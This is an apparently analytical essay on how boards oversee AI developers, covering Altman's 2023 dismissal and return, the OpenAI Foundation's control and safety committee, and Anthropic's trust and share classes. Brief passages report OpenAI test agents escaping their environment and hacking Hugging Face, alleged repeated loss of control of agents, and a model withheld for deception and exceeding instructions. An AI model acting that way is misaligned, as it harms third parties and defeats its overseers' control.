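OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, whereas Tesla's directors had barely bargained with theirs. Altman had his job back four days later, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it reorganized so it could take money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. Investors could not elect or remove its directors, so the directors were, on paper, unusually free to judge Sam Altman, the chief executive.

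### November 2023

Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. These three outsiders needed Sutskever's vote for a majority.

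On November 17, the four of them dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. OpenAI (2023) announced the same day that they had dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job. The statement gave no examples. The company named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and promised a formal search for a successor.

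The plan failed almost at once. The directors expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he quit. Murati spent her two days in charge pressing for Altman's return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. When Altman texted her to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). The directors then turned to Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

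Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to follow them, and nearly all of the 770 employees made the threat, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

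On November 21, the board agreed to rehire both men. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, but D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, also joined the board. Altman regained his seat in March 2024.

The directors clearly had the legal right to dismiss Altman. But if they had refused to reinstate him, they might have been left in charge of an organization with hardly any staff. Altman would have been doing similar work at Microsoft, where they could not supervise him.

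### A breakdown in trust

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the old board's statement had described its reasons accurately. The directors had dismissed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They had acted within their broad discretion and, as Taylor told reporters in remarks carried by the Daily Journal, in good faith. But they had hurried, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. They also failed to foresee that dismissing him would destabilize the company. The firm concluded that Altman's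 conduct "did not mandate removal".

That conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because a board can replace a chief executive for losing its trust, whether or not his conduct requires it.

The former directors gave their side at a trial in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, had sued Altman and OpenAI for abandoning the nonprofit mission that he had given $38 million to support. Toner testified that the board learned from social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). According to Lopatto (2026), she said this had not surprised her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She concluded that Altman was "not motivated" to help the directors supervise him.

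Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the launch of ChatGPT, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's testimony that Altman had lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner, who had published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety policy, off the board. McCauley also said that directors worried about potential conflicts of interest that Altman had not disclosed.

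Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer, a governance expert, testified that a board could not accept such conduct, Piedmont Exedra reported. He based this opinion on the lawyer's account and did not say whether that account was true.

Altman rejected the attacks on his honesty. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

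On May 18, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and threw out the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jurors never considered the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, so the verdict did not settle who was right. Few of the witnesses were neutral. Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the dispute, and Altman was defending his reputation.

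Even so, the review and the former directors agree that the directors had stopped trusting what Altman told them. They differ mainly on how serious this was. WilmerHale found that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal, but the dispute still matters for safety, because directors who cannot rely on the chief executive for information cannot supervise safety or much else. The ChatGPT launch is probably the strongest example of this problem, since several former directors described it in much the same way and it does not depend on interpreting Altman's motives.

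The testimony also fits what Mace and Eisenberg wrote about directors' access to information. OpenAI's outside directors had the formal independence that reformers recommend, but they learned about a major product from the internet. They acted only after Sutskever and Murati, who worked with Altman every day, had complained about how he managed people.

### The structure since October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. It had planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business but changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

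The Foundation owns about 26% of the company. It also holds Class N stock, a separate class that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its entire 26% and still choose the board. Class N stock is the kind of legal device Berle and Means described, except that a charity holds it instead of a financier.

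Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee effectively has a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments.

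The rule about ignoring money also matters for the Foundation. It is supposed to guard the mission without a normal investor's interest, but its stake is worth close to $200 billion, according to a September review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion, twice the minimum it had planned to spend in a year.

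Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the critics judged the result much better than OpenAI's first plan but still contrary to its charitable mission. They have since complained that OpenAI has not explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. Without a definition, outsiders cannot easily tell how far the committee's power extends.

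### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's eleven board members also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners. Taylor chairs both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Not For Private Gain noted that both banks are OpenAI customers, prominent enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

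Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are the only members of the Foundation's board who do not also sit on the company's board. Kolter chairs the safety committee, can attend all of the company's board meetings, and must receive the information that its directors regularly get. Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, about six weeks before California's deadline for adding a second director who serves only there. He used to lead OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he now advises a US government center that tests AI models. He also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

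*OpenAI Report Card* describes Christiano's appointment as the bare minimum the agreement required. The Foundation presents him as an independent voice who will challenge prevailing assumptions. Both could be accurate, since he is a serious safety researcher with one vote out of eleven.

A majority of the Foundation's board is six votes, so Kolter and Christiano could replace the company's directors only if four of the nine people who sit on both boards joined them. The Foundation's power over appointments therefore protects the company's board from investors much better than it protects the mission from the company's board. One benefit of the overlap is that most of the Foundation's directors know what the company's directors know. But Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, sees a risk to their judgment. She told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that "it's hard not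 to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Gioino writes that Altman picked these directors himself, but gives no evidence. D'Angelo, who is still on the board, was one of the four who dismissed Altman. Taylor and Summers joined as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, so he presumably found them acceptable, but that doesn't mean he selected them. OpenAI announced three more directors in March 2024, the same day it announced Altman's return to the board. D'Angelo, Summers and Taylor were the only directors until then, so they apparently chose the new directors without his vote.

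Altman may still have suggested or vetoed candidates in private. There seems to be no public account of who proposed each director. If OpenAI lists its shares, it will have to disclose who recommended new independent directors, though Ferri and colleagues found that most companies leave this out.

The claim that Altman selected the board is therefore unproven, but at least nine of the eleven Foundation directors joined as part of his return or later. That makes co-option 82% or more, far above the average that Coles and colleagues found. Their results suggest that such a board will be slower to dismiss its chief executive. However, co-option measures only when directors arrived, so it also counts Kolter and Christiano, whose main job is to check the company.

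### Deals with companies that Altman partly owns

At the trial, Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a stake. *OpenAI Report Card* puts these stakes at more than $2 billion across roughly nine companies. The largest is about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that Altman chaired until recently and that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. OpenAI also signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company and OpenAI business partner.

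None of this shows that OpenAI got a bad deal. It needs huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and it may have had good reasons to buy from these companies. But it matters whether directors with no stake in a deal examined its terms, and outsiders cannot easily check that.

OpenAI says it strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy in 2024. California's agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent and allows only independent directors on its audit, pay and nominating committees, but the board itself decides who is independent. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public.

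### Who decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, gives the first decision to Altman or somebody he designates. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and advises him. The Foundation's safety committee can overrule a decision to release the model. OpenAI (2025) described this as the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, and under California's agreement the committee can halt one. The arrangement resembles Fama and Jensen's separation of decision management from decision control.

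Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. These delays are better evidence of a working check than any legal document, because a committee that Altman controlled would be unlikely to hold up his products. Kolter did not say which models were involved or why the committee wanted to delay them.

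The committee's access to information is more doubtful. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had their own staff for overseeing the company. At the trial, Taylor called the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The critics think this remark ignores what OpenAI promised. But Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may be weak evidence of how he sees the committee.

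In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its experimental models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's review, OpenAI missed warnings. Its staff linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that they did not need to stop it, and the company realized that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had reported the attack. What the committee did beforehand is not publicly known. It has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could have intervened if it had known enough. A review just before release would have come too late, because the agents did the damage during testing.

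In November 2026, the attorney general who had negotiated California's agreement sued the Foundation and the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

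In September 2026, OpenAI also held back a model on its own initiative, canceling the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks a private company should not be the one to make it.

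No public record appears to show whether the safety committee asked for the cancellation, approved it or only heard about it afterward. The cancellation cannot be one of the two delays Kolter described, because he testified four months before it. If Altman and his staff made the decision themselves, it shows that they will sometimes give up a product for safety, but not that anyone can make them do so.

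### The five questions before and after 2025

| Question | November 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the directors? | The nonprofit's board | The Foundation's board, for both itself and the company |
| Who informs them? | Altman, and senior staff who complained about him | Mainly the company's management, but Kolter sees the company board's papers and staff have an anonymous hotline |
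| What do they depend on? | The independent directors owned no equity in OpenAI | Several directors have business ties to OpenAI, and the Foundation owns about 26% of it |
| Who can remove the chief executive? | A majority of the nonprofit's board | The company's board, which the Foundation can replace |
| Would a removal hold? | It lasted four days | Nobody has tried |

Directors now have better formal access to information than they had in 2023, though the Hugging Face attack raises doubts about how well that access works. They are probably less independent of the business than they were. A second dismissal also looks less likely than the first was, because every director knows that the chief executive returned last time.

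The most useful change may be that the safety committee can stop a product without dismissing anyone. The old board had few options between complaining to Altman and removing him. A delayed release annoys people, but it is unlikely to make nearly all of the staff threaten to quit, as Altman's dismissal did. The committee can therefore use this power repeatedly, as long as it learns of problems in time.

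### What the episode means for the theories of the board

The dismissal is strong evidence against the idea that boards are simply passive. Mace thought directors acted only in a crisis, but OpenAI's directors removed a celebrated chief executive while the company was growing quickly and no crisis was visible from outside. The dismissal is easier to reconcile with weaker versions of managerial hegemony theory, because the directors had long been poorly informed and needed the vote of one of Altman's own senior executives for a majority.

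His return is just as much a problem for the view that a legal power of dismissal is enough. The directors answered to no shareholders, and the independent ones owned no stock in the company, yet they could not make the dismissal last. Gioino reports that, according to the law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, the directors even damaged the mission they meant to protect.

Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, in which a chief executive draws power from the gap between him and his likely replacement, explains the reversal best. Replacing Altman meant losing the staff too, which the directors apparently missed when they compared him with Murati. The letter greatly widened that gap within days, although Altman had become no more able and nobody had answered the directors' complaint. Jenter and Lewellen found that outside pressure usually makes boards quicker to dismiss a chief executive,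 but at OpenAI the main pressure from an investor was to keep him.

The model does not show that the outcome was inevitable. The directors handled the dismissal badly, by WilmerHale's account, and they failed to persuade even the interim chief executives they had chosen. They might have kept Altman out if they had prepared a successor and shown the staff their evidence. But consulting more people beforehand would have given Altman time to organize his defense.

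## Anthropic, where a trust and the founders share control

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trustees who own none of the company's shares elect four of the seven directors, and the seven founders in practice elect the other three. The founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns, its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The law leaves most of that balancing to the directors, so it matters who picks them. The present arrangement dates from the company's public share offering, which closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026).

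### Five classes of shares

The prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
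| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

In the general vote, shareholders decide on shareholder proposals and elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The Class F share always carries 50.1% of that vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. A founder with ordinary supervoting shares loses control after selling too many of them, but Anthropic's founders could sell nearly all their stock and keep their majority.

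Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, Lichtenberg reports, and has pledged to donate 80% of their equity. On his figures, the seven founders held about a tenth of the company before the offering and would keep about 2% after their donations. Critics of supervoting shares would object that the founders will then bear very little of the cost of their mistakes, but they will also gain less from releasing a dangerous product early, which is the mistake that Anthropic's structure is supposed to prevent.

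*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google owned 13.4%. Rockefeller ousted the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana with a stake the size of Amazon's, but Amazon's shares have no vote in that kind of contest. If Amazon sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A shares, which still cannot outvote the founders.

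Both companies have other ways to apply pressure. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to the filing exhibits described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts cover when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment, but adds that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to influence the company.

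### When the founders disagree or leave

The other five founders are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the group decides how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow the split among the Class A votes.

Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 60% of the Class A votes are in favor. Then 60% of the votes attached to the founders' share also count in favor, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. Ordinary shareholders normally cannot affect the result, but they decide it whenever the founders are deadlocked.

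The best argument that shared founder control is itself a check is that Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him, and any group of four can outvote him, whereas Mark Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors without anyone's agreement. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) also points out that no single founder holds all of the powers described in the prospectus. The research on powerful chief executives found that groups tend to make less extreme decisions than one person does, which has some value at a company whose worst mistakes could be irreversible.

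The seven founders are a weaker check on the chief executive than they appear to be. Two of them are siblings, and most of the evidence on friendship between directors and chief executives suggests that people this close rarely vote against each other. The founders' votes also matter only when shareholders vote, and almost nothing a chief executive does in an ordinary week requires a shareholder vote.

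It weakens further as founders leave. The Class F share lasts until the founders' company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. If only three remain, two of them, possibly the Amodeis, can cast 50.1% of the general vote. Founder control can therefore pass to a smaller group before this limit takes effect.

Once the Class F share ends, Class A shareholders will elect the three general directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. Large American companies have mostly given up such boards because they slow shareholders down, but Anthropic seems to want to slow down a hostile buyer. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company after the Class F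 share ends.

### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board, which included both Amodeis, picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

Of the original five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Stubbs joined in October 2026. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

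The founders' direct influence over the trust has therefore faded with the first appointments, though not entirely. Before appointing a trustee, the other trustees must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. She can object before they make the appointment, but the notice requirement doesn't give her a veto.

Nasdaq would normally not allow a company's president to sit on that committee. Anthropic can put her there because the trust elects most of the board, which makes Anthropic a controlled company under the listing rules. The trust exists to check management, but its power to elect directors has freed management from one of the ordinary checks. This probably makes little difference for the three general directors, since the founders elect them anyway, but the advance notice about trustees matters more.

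The usual measure of co-option is of little use here. Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since it began, so practically everybody on the board or the trust arrived while he was in charge. Any company whose founder is still chief executive will score near 100%.

### What the trustees know and depend on

Trustees have a right to advance notice of certain major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force before the offering required notice if Anthropic planned to transfer a sufficiently capable model or if a majority of its shares were about to change hands. Anthropic could find a problem in safety testing, or decide to release a model despite one, without either of these events occurring.

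For that kind of information, the trustees rely mainly on the directors and the company's staff. Two of the trust's appointees make up the board's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both know how large organizations go wrong, but neither is an AI researcher, and none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

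That description is fair but not obviously a criticism. Bernanke and Fontaine have spent their careers on the kind of crisis that Anthropic says it fears, and a committee can hire technical advisers. Still, the research on outside directors found that they help least where outsiders struggle to learn about the business, and a company that trains frontier AI models is among the hardest to learn about.

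Money is less of a concern. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it said the trustees "hold no equity in Anthropic", whereas OpenAI's foundation owns about a quarter of the company it oversees. But trustees depend on each other to keep their positions. A trustee whom the rest find tiresome can be out within a year, and outsiders might never learn why. Corporate directors who object too often face a similar risk, but people other than their fellow directors vote in their elections.

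Anthropic has said that the parties able to sue the trustees for neglecting their duties would include the company and shareholders who had owned a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees are supposed to balance these parties' interests against everybody else's.

### What the trustees have done so far

The clearest evidence that the trust has any effect is that it has put Liddell, Narasimhan and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, on the board. Hastings is now the lead independent director, so the board has a senior member who does not work for either Amodei.

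The trust has been less successful at keeping those seats full. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave the trust's directors a majority, but another of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on October 7, according to loops. For about five months, while Anthropic was preparing one of the largest share offerings in history, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so on most questions the trust had lost the majority it was created to hold.

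There may have been a good reason for the delay. Zinner reports that the trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four board seats. Seeking that approval could slow the trustees down, and a refusal could stop them from filling the seat, so the trust can be sure of only three directors.

Accounts of the trust's other powers conflict. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. But Popular AI quotes the prospectus as giving the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, and finds that they act mainly by giving advice and choosing directors. Both accounts can be true if "block" means that the trustees hear about a plan in advance and get their directors to vote against it, as loops supposes. That power would be slower and less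 certain than that of OpenAI's foundation, whose safety committee can halt a release itself.

No public record appears to show the trustees changing a product decision. The obvious candidate is Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities that Anthropic made available only to selected organizations. The restriction reduced Anthropic's sales and fits the trust's purpose well. But management may have decided on it without prompting from the trustees, as OpenAI's management may have done without prompting from its own overseers with GPT-6.1 Astra.

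The trustees contribute the closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company intends to publish such a report every year, which would give them a regular way to speak in public. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress toward its mission that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". One sentence of criticism from the trustees in a future edition would be better evidence of their independence than any number of assurances.

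### How others could overrule the trust

Anthropic planned from the beginning for the possibility that the trust would prove to be a mistake. In its original description of the trust, Anthropic expected most changes to be agreed between the trustees and either the board or the shareholders. But it also included "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained more seats on the board.

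Press reports before the offering put the requirement at 85% of shareholder votes, but Anthropic's own description gave no figure. The charter that loops examined contained no such override. The trust's share could be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust consented, so the override had to be in the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

The 85% figure predates both the founders' special share and the employees' shares, so it may no longer apply. How the founders' share would affect such a threshold depends on which votes count. If the test were 85% of the general vote, the founders would start with 50.1% and need about 70% of the Class A votes to reach it. Outside investors could not reach it alone, because they have at most 49.9%. If the test counted only shares with a claim on profits, the founders' special share would add nothing, and Amazon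 and Google could together block a change.

Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. This fits a September report in Business Standard, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), that employees would receive a class of stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

If he is right, the offering changed who can discipline the trustees. Gioino wrote before the offering that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's safety mission. That veto now seems to belong to the founders and their staff. The trust is therefore much safer from impatient investors than it was, but less safe from the people it supervises.

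### What it would take to dismiss Dario Amodei

Suppose Amodei wanted to stay and the other founders supported him. These things would have to happen, in roughly this order.

1. *Somebody tells the directors what is wrong.* The chair is his sister, so the warning would probably have to reach Hastings, the safety committee or the trustees directly.

2. *Four directors vote against him.* On a full board, the trust's four directors can do this without the Amodeis or the third general director. With one of the trust's seats vacant and everybody else present, three votes out of six would not be enough.

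3. *If the trust's directors refuse, the trustees replace them.* They have the power to remove their directors and elect others. They might still have trouble with the seat that requires additional approval.

4. *The new majority dismisses him and appoints a successor.* He would lose his job but not his seat on the board, because the founders' votes elect that director.

5. *The dismissal survives.* The founders could not simply elect a friendlier board, as Zuckerberg could, since they control only three seats. They would have to overrule the trust.

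Public shareholders, Amazon and Google have no role in this sequence. Even an activist investor with an excellent case against Amodei could only try to persuade the trustees.

On paper, Amodei is easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk. A few trustees with no money at stake can begin the process, and the founders' majority cannot undo it alone. The process is weakest at the last step, where employees could block it. They could threaten to quit, as OpenAI's employees did when their loyalty decided the outcome there. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's employees also have a formal role in overruling the trust, so they could decide the matter by voting.

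Employees might not side with the chief executive. If they thought he had abandoned the company's mission, they could withhold their votes from the founders, and the trustees' decision would hold. Directors considering a dismissal would therefore have a strong reason to show employees their evidence.

### Ben & Jerry's, and guardians nobody can remove

The law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argued in 2026 that an arrangement like Anthropic's is workable because the trustees can be removed. They were writing about mission guardians, bodies that can override investors to protect a company's mission without a normal investor's stake in the result, and their main example was an ice cream company.

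When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board that chose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states responded by selling pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total, according to Fortune (2026). Fried told the magazine that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted", regardless of the damage to Unilever, and were hard to remove. He had assumed that nobody would copy the arrangement.

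The guardians did not get what they wanted either, because in 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, who kept selling the ice cream in the territories.

Fried thinks OpenAI's original nonprofit board had the same flaw, because nobody could correct its directors before they made a damaging mistake. After Altman's return, the board lost its most safety-minded members, and prominent safety researchers later left the company. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians whom nobody can remove can harm the mission as well as the investors. Removable guardians have a reason to consult others before acting, and investors have less reason to fear giving them power.

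The argument is persuasive about rash guardians but less so about expensive ones, because guardians sometimes have to cost investors money to do their job. The pension funds' sales show that some investors disliked the Ben & Jerry's decision, but Unilever had agreed to a board that could make unpopular decisions. A power of removal would also not have fixed some causes of OpenAI's failure, such as poor preparation and directors who knew too little.

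The opposite worry is that removable guardians will not resist when it matters. Suppose the trustees want to stop a release that they expect to do harm *H*. If the founders and staff overrule them, the release goes ahead and the trust also loses its future influence, which the trustees value at *V*. With a probability *q* of being overruled, resisting is worthwhile only if

(1 − *q*) × *H* > *q* × *V*,

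which means that *q* has to be below *H* ÷ (*H* + *V*).

If the harm is 10 and the trust's future influence is worth 30, the trustees will resist only when the chance of losing is below 25%. If the harm is 90, they will resist when it is below 75%. Trustees who can be removed would therefore oppose a chief executive over an obvious catastrophe but let smaller dangers pass, saving their influence for a fight that may never come. That would be tolerable if catastrophes were easy to recognize in advance, but at an AI company they may look like a series of smaller risks, each too minor to fight over.

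It also matters who can remove a guardian. Investors with that power can protect themselves against a guardian that wastes their money, whereas a chief executive who shares it protects himself from supervision. Fried and Reiter's argument is strongest when investors hold the power. Anthropic seems to have moved toward letting its chief executive help remove a guardian, although the founders can't do so without employees' support.

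Some protection would remain even then, because the founders would have to overrule the trust more or less openly, at a listed company, with thousands of employees aware of the reason. Trustees who expected to lose could still refuse to back down, and management might compromise to avoid the embarrassment of overruling them. This works only if the trustees are willing to lose their positions, which is easier for people like Bernanke, who have no equity in the company and do not need the prestige.

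Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, discussed the structure as an experiment in corporate governance with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. Anthropic also called the trust an experiment in 2023, and said it was not yet ready to recommend it to others. The first real evidence of how the structure works may come from an ordinary commercial disappointment rather than a fight over the chief executive. Sharma (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, falling due in the year after September 2026. It kept about $117 billion from the offering, so for now it can afford to delay a model.

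## Whether evidence from ordinary companies applies to AI developers

The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic are too new to have much of a record, so predictions about them lean heavily on research into other companies. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Boards of ordinary companies seldom restrain a chief executive who is succeeding.
2. AI companies' boards resemble those boards in the ways that matter.
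3. AI companies' boards will therefore seldom restrain a chief executive who is succeeding.

There is fairly good evidence that chief executives can dominate the boards of ordinary companies. Boards do remove executives after bad results, but they gain friendly directors in good years, and in the bargaining model even sensible directors stop monitoring a successful chief executive closely. Whether the same is true of AI developers therefore depends mostly on how much they resemble ordinary companies. Evidence from ordinary companies probably overstates the board's power at Meta and SpaceX, where the founder can outlast any board that opposes him. It is harder to tell how well that evidence applies to OpenAI and Anthropic.

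Most AI developers have not given their boards an unusual role in safety, at least on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve developers and gave nine of them 10% or less for board oversight of risk. In most cases, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead with a model. OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25% because its board received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards but had no designated risk committee (it now has one). The scores are based on what companies promised, so they are better evidence about the nine that promised little than about the two that promised a lot.

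### Losses, and danger during success

Research on dismissal is mostly about whether chief executives lose their jobs after their company's shares do badly. The worry about AI companies, however, is that an executive will take excessive risks or gather power while the company prospers.

Suppose a chief executive skips some safety work, which raises profits every year but carries a 2% annual chance of a disaster. There is about an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one. If so, a board that judges him by returns will see excellent results and rate him above a careful executive throughout the decade.

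Shareholders might also not bear most of the damage. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm in total, and skipping some safety work would gain the company $30 billion but raise the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The shareholders can lose no more than their $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $10 billion and they come out $20 billion ahead. A board that served its shareholders perfectly would therefore approve, even though the total expected harm is $100 billion. An executive might also gather power without costing the shareholders anything.

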